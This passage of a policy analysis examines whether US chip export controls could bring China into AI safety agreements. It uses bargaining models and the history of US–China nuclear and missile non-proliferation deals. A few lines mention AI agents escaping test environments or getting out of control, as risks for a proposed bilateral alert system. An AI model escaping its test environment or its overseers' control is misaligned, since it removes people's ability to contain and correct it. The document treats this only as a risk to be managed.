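Even if a wide American lead made Beijing want a deal, Beijing might not trust the United States to keep one. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell called this kind of difficulty a commitment problem. A state that expects to grow weaker knows its rival will be able to demand better terms later, so it may put little trust in a promise made today.

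Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and China divide 100 units of advantage every year for ten years. China can force a showdown now, perhaps with a crash programme and economic retaliation. That would fix its share at 40 a year, but each country would lose 50 in total, leaving China with 350 and the United States with 550. If China bargains instead, it grows weaker, and from the second year the United States needs to offer it only 20 a year. Even if China received all 100 units in the first year, it would end up with 100 + 9 × 20 = 280, so it chooses the showdown.

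Both countries would do better if the United States paid China 36 every year, which would give China 360 in total and the United States 640. The deal fails because the United States would have no reason to keep paying 36 once 20 was enough. It would fail even if each government knew what the other was thinking, because China worries about what the United States will want later.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this problem to an American lead in AI. They add that a country's intentions can change as well as its power, because new people take office and those already there change their minds. A president might publicly promise restraint, but American voters may not punish a successor who breaks a promise to China for America's benefit. China also saw Washington change its policy on selling it chips three times in 2025.

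The stronger country also has less reason to make the promise at all. When Trump and Xi met in September and agreed on the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A two-year lead would give him more reason to be reluctant.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has a simple model of when an AI agreement between two powers would last. An agreement is more stable if breaking it would barely improve a country's chance of winning the race, and if breaking it would make a catastrophe much more likely. With a wide American lead, China would gain little by breaking the agreement, since it would probably lose the race anyway, which supports McGuire's argument. But the United States might be giving up a near-certain win by staying in, so it would be more tempted than China to break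 the agreement.

In the worst case, China would threaten war rather than wait for talks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which an American company automates almost all remote work and China threatens war unless American development slows. The two governments then agree to inspections that apply mostly to the United States. The wide American lead produces an agreement in this scenario, but only after a risk of nuclear war that few people would accept for the sake of an agreement. Patell and Guest think such a threat is less likely if China is unsure how large the American lead is or expects it to be temporary.

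McGuire would probably answer that Beijing doesn't need to trust American goodwill. The United States also wants to keep pathogens and hacking tools from criminals, so it would have its own reasons to honour rules against spreading them. It kept to the 1963 nuclear test ban while it was well ahead. And China, with few alternatives, might prefer an unreliable promise to none. This answer is fairly good for rules about non-state actors, but much weaker for limits on America's most advanced models, which McGuire expects to bring Beijing into negotiations.

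### Would fear of punishment keep China honest?

McGuire writes that an agreement today would be "impossible to verify", but he expects China to comply later because better American AI would expose cheating. Both claims can be true if AI makes American intelligence agencies much better at detecting violations. How much AI would help depends on which rule they are checking. They don't need advanced AI to notice that a Chinese company has published a dangerous model, but an incident that a company hides on its own servers is much harder to find, because even a very capable model can't analyse records it doesn't have.

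Maximum pressure would also make it harder to punish China for breaking an agreement. The obvious punishment would be to cut off chips, but Washington would already have done that. It would need some other threat, such as financial sanctions or cyberattacks, which could start a wider conflict. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that restraints on AI probably need credible deterrence, and mentions military force as an extreme possibility. It also warns that open hostility between the two countries could make even basic diplomacy impossible.

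### When pressure helps

China's choice about joining a shared regime came down to whether the benefit *b*, less the cost *c*, exceeded the expected loss *pL* from American misuse of its disclosures. Pressure adds a penalty for staying out, *s*. China now joins if

*b* − *c* + *s* > *pL*

The table shows how different kinds of pressure change the result, using the earlier invented numbers (*b* = 10, *c* = 4 and *L* = 20) and a 40% chance that Washington misuses what China discloses.

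| Situation | *s* | *p* | *L* | *b* − *c* + *s* | *pL* | Does China join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added pressure | 0 | 0.4 | 20 | 6 | 8 | No |
| A penalty that changes nothing else | 5 | 0.4 | 20 | 11 | 8 | Yes |
| The same penalty, with more distrust and more to lose | 5 | 0.5 | 28 | 11 | 14 | No |
| Pressure that continues even if China joins | 0 | 0.5 | 28 | 6 | 14 | No |
| A much larger penalty | 12 | 0.5 | 28 | 18 | 14 | Yes |

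Maximum pressure could raise *p*, because American officials trying to close every loophole would be eager for information about Chinese chips. It could also raise *L*, because a Chinese company with only one remaining source of compute would suffer more from losing it. With these numbers, pressure raises the expected loss from 8 to 14. If the penalty is below 6, joining is therefore less attractive than it was without pressure, and China joins only if the penalty is above 8.

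The penalty counts only if China can escape it by joining. McGuire would keep the export controls whatever China did about safety, so they add nothing to *s*. The penalty in his plan is indirect, because if China stays out, it faces American AI with no agreed restraints. This penalty could be large, but only if the American lead is wide and Beijing believes Washington would restrain itself under a deal.

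Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would make the penalty direct. They argue that China will never accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. This threat adds to *s* because China can avoid the punishment by agreeing. It also brings back the bargaining over controls that McGuire wants to avoid.

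Beijing was publicly hostile to one proposal that combined cooperation with pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development, eventually in coordination with authoritarian governments, while keeping the American lead. It also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Beijing called the proposal a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xi still agreed to the alert system later that month.

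### Are chips a good bargaining chip?

In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House doubts that the controls give Washington much lasting power over China. Smugglers get around them, and developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. A country's advantage in AI also depends on how quickly it puts the technology to use, which may not require the largest model. Chatham House would add controls on who can use advanced models and for what purposes, and would have allies adopt them too. The paper includes little on how China would behave in negotiations, so it mostly challenges McGuire's belief that Washington can widen its lead.

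McGuire's reply is that the controls become more effective as AI needs more compute. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, he said DeepSeek's success in 2025 had not surprised him, because a well-funded company could still build a good model with relatively few chips. He expects that to become much harder. The host, Sebastian Mallaby, had supported the controls in 2022 but now had doubts. He thought a lead of three to six months mattered less than how quickly each country built useful applications. McGuire answered that no amount of skill at building applications could overcome a lead of 18 to 24 months.

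If the controls are losing force, Washington should trade them away soon, while China still wants them lifted, but if they are gaining force, it should wait. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) criticized Trump for already giving China access to H200 chips for little in return, and said China did not want them. Companies such as Moonshot seem to want the chips much more than Beijing does, so offering chips may not win many concessions from the officials who would sign an agreement.

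### A race or a stag hunt?

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that one country can win without the other losing. They compare AI to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter does best to join the stag hunt if everyone else does, but will go hungry waiting for the stag if the others have gone after rabbits. For the United States and China, the stag represents both avoiding dangerous mistakes and gaining commercially from AI.

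Say that a share of the stag is worth 10, a rabbit is worth 6, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Each hunter should cooperate if the other is more than 60% likely to. The main obstacle is then a lack of trust, which is why Babic and Wong, two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, recommend transparency and international institutions. Pressure might help too. If it cut the value of the rabbit to 4, any chance above 40% would be enough. But pressure would fail if it also made each hunter think the other was likely to leave the hunt.

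Babic and Wong infer a stag hunt from the fact that many people can use the same AI model at once, while its owner can still exclude some of them. But those two features don't determine what kind of game the two governments are in. If racing ahead while the other country held back were worth 12, each would race even if it were sure the other would cooperate, so more trust wouldn't help. An alert system for escaped AI agents looks like a stag hunt, since neither country gains much by ignoring the other's warning. A limit on the most advanced models probably doesn't, at least while both governments believe the leader will gain a great military advantage.

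### Facts and acceptable risks

Some of this dispute is about facts. Over the next year or two, it should become clearer how much the November rule widens the American lead, whether Chinese companies can make up for lost chips with better methods, and whether China becomes more or less willing to discuss safety as the lead grows.

Other disagreements are about which risks to accept. The first is how long to wait for the American lead to grow. McGuire puts the current lead at eight months. If Chinese developers advanced at half the American pace, the lead would grow by half a month each month, reaching 18 months after 20 months and 24 months after 32. Anyone who expects an AI-assisted epidemic or a major attack on hospitals within that time will want a modest agreement now, even if a tougher one might be available later.

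Maximum pressure might slow the spread of dangerous AI somewhat even without China's agreement. If Chinese open models fell further behind, criminals would have to wait longer for free models with the capabilities that American companies withhold, though developers elsewhere could still publish similar models.

If pressure failed to bring Beijing to an agreement, McGuire's argument about safety talks would fail, but he would still want the controls. He thinks China's use of AI for cyberattacks, military operations and spying may soon be the largest threat to the security of the United States and its allies. On the podcast, he said that officials in 2022 had expected the controls to be worthwhile in any case. MacCarthy, who wants looser controls, accepts more risk from a capable China because he thinks it will become capable anyway.

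## What does the nuclear and missile record with China show?

In the 1990s the United States asked China to help stop the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles, while penalising Chinese companies for selling the technology to make them. This is the closest precedent for the current AI policy. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2012), a Congressional Research Service report, covers two decades of these dealings.

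The missile disputes concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary guidelines from 1987. Its members restrict exports of missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and of the parts and equipment for making them. China did not help draft the guidelines and was not a member. But American law required the president either to penalise foreign companies that supplied such items to a missile programme or to waive the penalty.

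### Missiles for Pakistan

In June 1991 President George H. W. Bush's administration sanctioned two state-owned Chinese companies for supplying Pakistan with technology for the M-11, a short-range missile. According to Kan's *China* (2003), the sanctions blocked exports of missile technology, fast computers and American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. China had launched its first foreign satellite only the year before and was trying to build a business launching them.

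China got the sanctions lifted by promising to follow the missile guidelines. It made a vague statement in November 1991, after the US secretary of state visited Beijing. It then sent a secret letter on 1 February 1992, and three weeks later said publicly that it would follow the guidelines once the sanctions ended. Bush waived the sanctions on 23 March, nine months after they took effect.

That November, China delivered 34 complete M-11 missiles to Pakistan, as a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center later told the Senate. Two months before the delivery, Bush had approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. In 2003 Kan suggested that China may have delivered the missiles in retaliation, but by 2012 thought that China had probably planned the delivery anyway.

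The Clinton administration sanctioned 11 Chinese aerospace organisations in August 1993 for sending Pakistan equipment for M-11 missiles, not for sending whole missiles. American satellite makers objected within days. The State Department thought the sanctions stopped all satellite exports to China, while the Commerce Department thought they stopped none. In January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites, giving up much of the penalty nine months before China promised anything new.

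China made a new, more exact promise on 4 October 1994, agreeing not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The phrase "inherently capable" mattered because a missile advertised with a heavy warhead and a short range can fly further if the buyer fits a lighter warhead. The US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, called the ban "global and verifiable", according to Scherr (1994), in *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*. The sanctions ended on 1 November, and Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, remarked that history had repeated itself.

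Washington still had not decided what to do about the 34 complete missiles, which called for harsher sanctions than parts did. In September 1999, American intelligence agencies publicly confirmed that Pakistan had them. Five days later, the State Department replied that sanctions needed a "high standard of evidence" and that it had not yet reached a decision. The decision did not come until November 2000, eight years after the delivery. A Senate committee accused the administration of using "bureaucratic maneuvers" to delay the finding. Officials who want to avoid imposing a penalty have a reason not to make the finding that triggers it, and an AI agreement with automatic penalties could have the same problem.

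### Ring magnets

In February 1996 the *Washington Times* reported that a state-owned Chinese company had sold 5,000 ring magnets to the laboratory of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment. The magnets hold up the spinning cylinders in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The order was worth about $70,000.

The penalty could have been far larger than the sale. Under American law, China could have lost access to the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods. Christopher had the bank suspend new financing for a month, and Boeing and Westinghouse stood to lose business. Chinese negotiators pointed out that ring magnets were not on the "trigger list" of items restricted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China had joined in 1992. The Americans conceded this but said the sale broke the spirit of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times'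 *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*.

In May the United States dropped the threat. China promised not to assist "unsafeguarded nuclear facilities", meaning those the International Atomic Energy Agency does not inspect, and agreed to consult on export controls. The US administration also accepted that Chinese leaders had not known about the sale, although the CIA director reportedly thought officials at some level had approved it.

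It is hard to say how well China kept this promise. In September 1996 the CIA reportedly found that the same company had sold a special furnace and diagnostic equipment to unsafeguarded facilities in Pakistan. The State Department never publicly said whether the sale came before or after the pledge. But a year later China issued regulations that allowed nuclear exports only to facilities under inspection, which made its foreign ministry's pledge Chinese law.

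### Reactors in return for a promise on Iran

On Iran, the United States could offer China something besides the end of a punishment. In 1985 President Reagan sent Congress an agreement that would let American companies sell nuclear reactors to China. Congress barred its use until a president certified that China was behaving responsibly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation.

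China had planned to build Iran a plant near Isfahan for turning uranium ore into the gas that centrifuges enrich, but it cancelled the project. Shortly before Clinton and President Jiang Zemin met in Washington in October 1997, the Chinese foreign minister gave his American counterpart a secret letter promising that China would start no new nuclear projects in Iran after finishing two small ones. Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998, and the reactor agreement took effect in March, nearly 13 years after Reagan submitted it.

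The promise was soon tested when American officials learned that a Chinese company had been negotiating in January to sell Iran hundreds of tons of a chemical used in making uranium gas, using false documents about who would receive it. Washington protested and Beijing stopped the sale, according to press accounts that Kan cites. Congress was still reviewing the reactor agreement when it heard about the case, so Beijing had a lot to lose.

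Other pressures help explain China's decision. Iran may have been unable to pay for the Isfahan plant, and it had turned to Russia for a reactor. Israel, which sold arms to China, had also objected to the Chinese projects. But China had already given Iran a blueprint for the plant, and Iran kept it after China cancelled the construction. In 2003 the director of the CIA warned that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from the 1997 commitment.

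Even so, the reactor trade grew. In 2007 Westinghouse contracted to supply China with four reactors, in a sale announced at $8 billion. In 2015 President Obama submitted a new 30-year agreement, which Congress let stand. A government that breaks its word on Iran can lose this kind of trade year after year, whereas a waiver for past sales benefits it only once.

### The missile pledge of 2000

By 2000 the United States had evidence of further Chinese missile sales to Pakistan and Iran. It had stopped processing licences for American satellites to fly on Chinese rockets, and US law required it to impose or waive sanctions. *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2000) contains the texts of the exchange that followed on 21 November. China said it had no intention of helping any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It also promised to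 publish a list of controlled items and require a government licence to export them.

*China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reports that the State Department announced its side of the deal less than an hour later. The United States would waive the sanctions on Chinese companies, resume processing satellite licences and discuss extending an agreement on commercial launches. It sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian buyers instead, although a spokesman admitted that this would have very little economic effect. When a reporter asked him whether the deal was hermetically sealed, he said there would be no leakage "if the rules are applied".

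In the first months of 2001 a Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile parts. President George W. Bush's administration imposed sanctions again on 1 September 2001. China seems to have treated contracts signed before the pledge as exempt, because Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, asked it to stop doing so in February 2002. China published the promised list in August 2002, 21 months after the pledge, but Bush kept the sanctions because he doubted China would enforce it.

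These sanctions reached beyond the company that had made the sales. Under an amendment named after Senator Jesse Helms, a penalty for one Chinese company's missile exports could apply to the Chinese government's activities in missiles, electronics, space and military aircraft. China therefore lost all access to American satellites. Chinese space engineers who had no part in the sales to Pakistan would have found this as unfair as Chinese software companies find the chip controls today.

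### The trouble with offering satellites

Satellite launches were an attractive reward because China wanted the business and American companies wanted cheap rockets. But those rockets used much of the same technology as China's nuclear missiles. The CIA compared 11 kinds of technology in space rockets and long-range missiles. Six were the same in both and four were similar, leaving only the warhead unique to missiles.

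After Chinese rockets destroyed American-made satellites in launch accidents in 1995 and 1996, engineers from the manufacturers took part in the accident reviews. The State Department and congressional investigators came to believe that the companies had shared knowledge that could improve Chinese missiles. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing for $32 million in 2003. The American commander in the Pacific thought the missiles had improved "only incrementally", but Congress was more worried, and in 1998 it voted to move satellite licences from the Commerce Department back to the stricter State Department.

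One policy used satellites to win China's help against the spread of missiles, while another tried to keep China from improving its own missiles. The reactors raised a similar worry, since some people feared that their sealed pumps could help China build better nuclear submarines. The same conflict would arise if Washington offered advanced AI chips in exchange for Chinese limits on publishing dangerous models. The chips might secure a useful promise, but China might also use them to train its next generation of military AI.

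### What changed in China's exports

China now supplies other countries' weapons programmes much less directly than it did in 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) cites US government reports that the Chinese government is no longer directly involved in transferring nuclear and missile technology. Companies and individuals in China still sell relevant goods, particularly to Iran and North Korea. In April 2026 the State Department identified entities in China as Iran's main source of a range of equipment and technology for its missile programme.

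American officials have disagreed for decades about how much of this trade Beijing could stop. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, told Politico in 2017 that China had not devoted the effort or resources to stopping it, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice". A promise by Beijing to keep Chinese companies from spreading dangerous AI models would likewise be worth little without people to enforce it.

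The record of sanctions against particular companies is mixed. By late 2012 the second Bush administration and the Obama administration had imposed sanctions on Chinese entities 30 times. About half of those that Bush sanctioned were repeat offenders. But by 2006 some of the worst, including the arms company NORINCO, had started to seek American training in export controls, which Kan takes as evidence that sanctions were hurting their business. NORINCO's president signed a statement on non-proliferation in December 2008, but in July 2011 the company was one of three that tried to sell $200 million of weapons to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, despite United Nations sanctions.

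China's reforms often came just before a meeting with American leaders. It joined a committee of nuclear exporters 13 days before the Washington summit of 1997, and issued rules on dual-use nuclear goods ten days before Clinton and Jiang met in Beijing in June 1998. It published rules on missile and biological exports in the two months before the Bush–Jiang summit of October 2002. Beijing seems to have treated non-proliferation largely as part of its relationship with Washington. Progress was therefore possible whenever the relationship mattered to Beijing, but a quarrel about something else could stop it.

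### China inside and outside the regimes

Several international arrangements share the work of controlling dangerous exports, and China belongs to only some of them.

| Arrangement | What it does | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Bars the spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised states | Joined in 1992 as one of the five |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Sets common rules for nuclear exports | Joined in 2004 |
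| Missile Technology Control Regime | Sets guidelines for missile exports | Applied in 2004 and is still outside |
| Australia Group | Covers exports useful for chemical and biological weapons | Applied in the 2000s and is still outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including some chip technology | Applied in the 2000s and is still outside |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Organises the interception of suspicious shipments | Has not joined |

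China's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not end the dispute over its reactor sales to Pakistan. The group's rules forbid building reactors in a country that keeps some of its nuclear sites closed to inspectors, as Pakistan does, but they exempt contracts that a supplier signed before it joined. China signed a contract for a second Pakistani reactor on 5 May 2004 and joined the group on 28 May. In 2010 Chinese companies contracted to build two more, which Beijing said were based on a 2003 agreement. The United States accepts only the first two reactors as consistent with the rules. An agreement on AI models would need to deal with the same problem, since a developer could rush to release its most dangerous weights just before the rules took effect.

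China's application to the missile regime failed because the members had doubts about its exports. Critics also feared that membership would exempt China from some American sanctions, give it access to shared intelligence and let it block decisions, which the members make by consensus. Russia's conduct suggests that the last fear was reasonable. Russia belongs to three of the four export control regimes, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in 2026 that Russia had been vetoing additions to their control lists. SIPRI also found that China's interest in joining faded as its applications stalled. Beijing says it follows the missile guidelines anyway, but it has no vote on changing them.

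The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States announced in 2003, reminded Beijing of the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship. In 1993 American officials had insisted on inspecting the ship because they believed it was carrying chemicals for Iran, but the inspectors found none. China said the initiative might allow military interceptions beyond what international law permits. Yet in 2004 John Bolton, then the State Department's top arms control official, said China had quietly helped with some interceptions, including one of chemicals that North Korea could have used in its nuclear weapons programme. Beijing was evidently willing to help stop particular shipments without joining an initiative whose members might one day stop Chinese shipments.

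China has also challenged export controls at the United Nations. In 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, which objected to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. The resolution lets China present itself as a defender of poorer countries while objecting to rules that limit its own purchases. Many of those countries have no stake in the rivalry over chips but dislike being told what they may buy, so they would make the same complaint about any AI regime that depended on restricting exports.

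SIPRI worries that both powers are now damaging the multilateral regimes, whose controls are supposed to apply to everyone and rest on shared security reasons. The United States has used controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, and China has used them to retaliate against the United States and to punish Japan. If a government can refuse a licence because of a tariff dispute, other governments have less reason to believe its officials when they cite the danger of a weapon.

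### Quarrels about other things

The talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons show how a narrow financial measure can upset a much larger negotiation. China hosted the talks, which also included the United States, Russia, Japan and the two Koreas. On 15 September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in the Chinese territory of Macau, as a money-laundering concern because of its North Korean customers. Four days later in Beijing, North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons.

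The Macau authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. North Korea stayed away from the talks for more than a year, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear weapon. Officials who supported the Treasury's action argued that it had given Washington unexpected leverage, because banks elsewhere also began to avoid North Korean money. But Washington found it hard to lift that pressure in exchange for concessions. It agreed in early 2007 to release the funds but at first could not find a bank willing to move them, and the Bank of China refused. The money went through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a Russian bank in June, and North Korea shut down its main reactor in July.

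China did not leave the talks over Banco Delta Asia, and it voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea after the nuclear test. The case is therefore weak evidence that American financial measures make China itself stop cooperating. It is better evidence that a department with its own legal powers can disrupt another department's diplomacy, and that undoing a restriction can take months when private companies have to help.

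US arms sales to Taiwan have disrupted cooperation more directly. China left talks on arms sales to the Middle East after Bush approved the sale of F-16s to Taiwan in 1992. In 1998 it reportedly offered to stop selling missiles to Iran if Washington refused to sell Taiwan missile defences, but the two governments did not agree. A Chinese official complained in 2002 that arms sales to Taiwan were "also a kind of proliferation".

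On 17 July 2024 China suspended arms control and non-proliferation consultations with the United States, again citing arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held a round in November 2023, the first in almost five years, even though Washington had tightened its chip controls about three weeks earlier. The chip controls may still matter to Beijing, which could have had several reasons for the suspension and announced the most useful one. But even if the two governments settled their dispute over chips completely, China could still suspend AI talks over the next arms sale to Taiwan.

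### Rivals with separate tools

Washington and Moscow cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons for decades while Western governments restricted what the Soviet bloc could buy. Brundage and Werner (2025) use this history in *America First Meets Safety First* to argue that competition and cooperation on AI can coexist. A committee called CoCom coordinated the Western controls from 1949 to 1994, covering weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods such as computers. During that time the two superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together and helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

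They also shared information. In August 1977 the Soviet government told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed it, and South Africa abandoned its preparations after pressure from several governments.

The Soviet case is closer to the chip controls than the Chinese sanctions are, because CoCom kept the Soviet bloc from getting technology for its own use, and the Soviets could not have ended those controls by changing what they sold to other countries. But the nuclear rules did not depend on the goods CoCom was withholding, whereas a rule about who may hold large amounts of compute would cover the same chips the United States is trying to keep from China.

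In 1998 and 1999 Washington sanctioned Russian institutes for helping Iran with missiles, but it kept paying for Nunn-Lugar, its programme for securing Russia's weapons after the Soviet collapse. Neither effort appears to have wrecked the other. A wider breakdown in relations later damaged the programme. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and, after the West punished it for seizing Crimea, ended most of the remaining work on securing nuclear material.

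The United States tried a much smaller version with China. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a training centre for nuclear security in China. Congress had just limited that year's spending on any such centre outside the former Soviet Union to $500,000 until the Pentagon reported on its plans. A lawmaker who would not pay to guard Chinese uranium is unlikely to pay for better security for Chinese AI models, even if this would also protect Americans.

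### Punishing supply and denying capability

The sanctions of the 1990s punished China for what it sold to others. China could regain its satellite business by ending its help to Pakistan's missile program, while keeping all of its own missiles. Washington lifted the sanctions of 1991 and 1993 in return for China's promises, without waiting for its conduct to change. In the earlier calculation of whether China would join a shared regime, these sanctions count towards *s*, the penalty that China can escape by agreeing.

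Most of the chip controls have no such exit, because they are meant to keep China from having the capability, however carefully Chinese companies guard their models. SIPRI distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients, from sanctions, which single out a country or company in order to change its behaviour. The chip controls single out a country as sanctions do, but they are as permanent as export controls because they include no conditions on behaviour that China could meet to end them.

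China's promises of 1992 to 2000 are poor evidence that it will cooperate on AI while the chip controls remain, because in each of those cases Washington had something to give back. If Washington treats the chip controls as permanent, it will need to offer something else. The reactor agreement is the most encouraging model because it gave China a continuing benefit mostly separate from the weapons in dispute.

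The two kinds of measure can overlap, however. The Helms amendment made a punishment for selling missile parts work like a ban on a whole industry. Some AI measures could also punish conduct. Washington could restrict a Chinese company for copying an American model through thousands of false accounts, and lift the restriction when the company stopped. But it would have to keep the restriction in place until then. In 2007 the Bush administration permanently waived a part of its sanctions on NORINCO that could have affected an estimated $12 billion of imports from other Chinese producers, without citing any new Chinese cooperation. Chinese officials who remember such cases may expect commercial pressure to end a penalty sooner than good behaviour would.

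The nuclear record is probably too pessimistic a guide to cooperation on AI in one respect. China had strategic reasons to arm Pakistan, a partner against India, and commercial reasons to sell to Iran. It has no comparable reason to give a terrorist group a tool for making pathogens. Promising to keep dangerous AI from such groups would be a much smaller concession for China than giving up the M-11 missile trade was.

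But dangerous technology can reach terrorists even if its supplier doesn't want it to. In the early 1980s China gave Pakistan a design for a nuclear weapon that China had tested in 1966. Two decades later Libya turned out to have a copy, which it had bought from A. Q. Khan's private smuggling network. Beijing had chosen to give the design to one friendly government, but had no control over where it went next. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights doesn't choose even the first recipient, because anyone can download them.

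## What have the two governments agreed on AI while controls were in force?

Since American chip controls took effect in October 2022, the United States and China have made more agreements about AI than critics of the controls might expect. Most require very little of either government, though, and it is often unclear whether they led to anything.

### The first talks, 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of AI. The United States had tightened its chip controls a month before.

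Those officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, which is how it had used climate talks before. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI.

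The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules. On the same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. The delegations announced no agreement, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi made one joint statement, in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, because it had adopted the same policy for itself in 2022, and China had shown no sign of wanting to automate the decision. The presidents didn't agree on any way to verify compliance. Still, the statement was worth the small effort it took, because officials in either country can now cite it if a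 general proposes an automated launch system.

Sixteen days after the Lima meeting, Washington extended its chip controls to high-bandwidth memory. Beijing confined its retaliation to trade, banning sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day, and did not disown the nuclear statement. This is only weak evidence that AI agreements can survive new controls, because disowning the statement would have caused wide alarm without hurting American companies.

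### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The two governments' talks on AI lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. That February, China signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, and the United States refused to sign. Interest in talks revived only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and limited access to selected organisations.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described China's reaction to Mythos in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, DigiChina's collection of comments by specialists. Beijing first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for shutting Chinese users out. It then worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. Lee thought this worry gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on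 misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the result only as an idea that the leaders discussed but did not formalise.

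The leaders seem to have promised nothing about chips. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, thought the visit was mainly meant to reaffirm an October 2025 pledge that neither country would take steps the other saw as major escalation, especially through export controls. As far as he could tell, the leaders did not reaffirm it. China therefore agreed to talk about AI without any public assurance that Washington would keep the chip rules unchanged.

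### An agreement reached in trade talks

Relations on AI got worse before the next meeting. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

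Twelve days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier for the economy, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok report. He told CNBC he hoped the two governments would start discussing protocols so that they could agree on the main risks, whether from out-of-control AI agents or from non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026).

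That remark is one of the clearest official signs that the dialogue is meant to cover terrorists and criminals as well as accidents. But Bessent was expressing a hope for future talks, and he did not claim that China had accepted any particular rule.

Security officials and diplomats had handled AI safety in Geneva in 2024, but this time trade negotiators did. He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative had met to negotiate trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

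This arrangement helps because Bessent and He meet often and their presidents listen to them. But they also negotiate over rare earths and tariffs, which makes it easier for either of them to trade a safety promise for something else. They are also less likely than a technical delegation to know how a model escapes from a test environment.

### The September texts

The presidents approved the arrangement when Xi visited Washington later that week. Each government then published its own summary. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American summary, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese one as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

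| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
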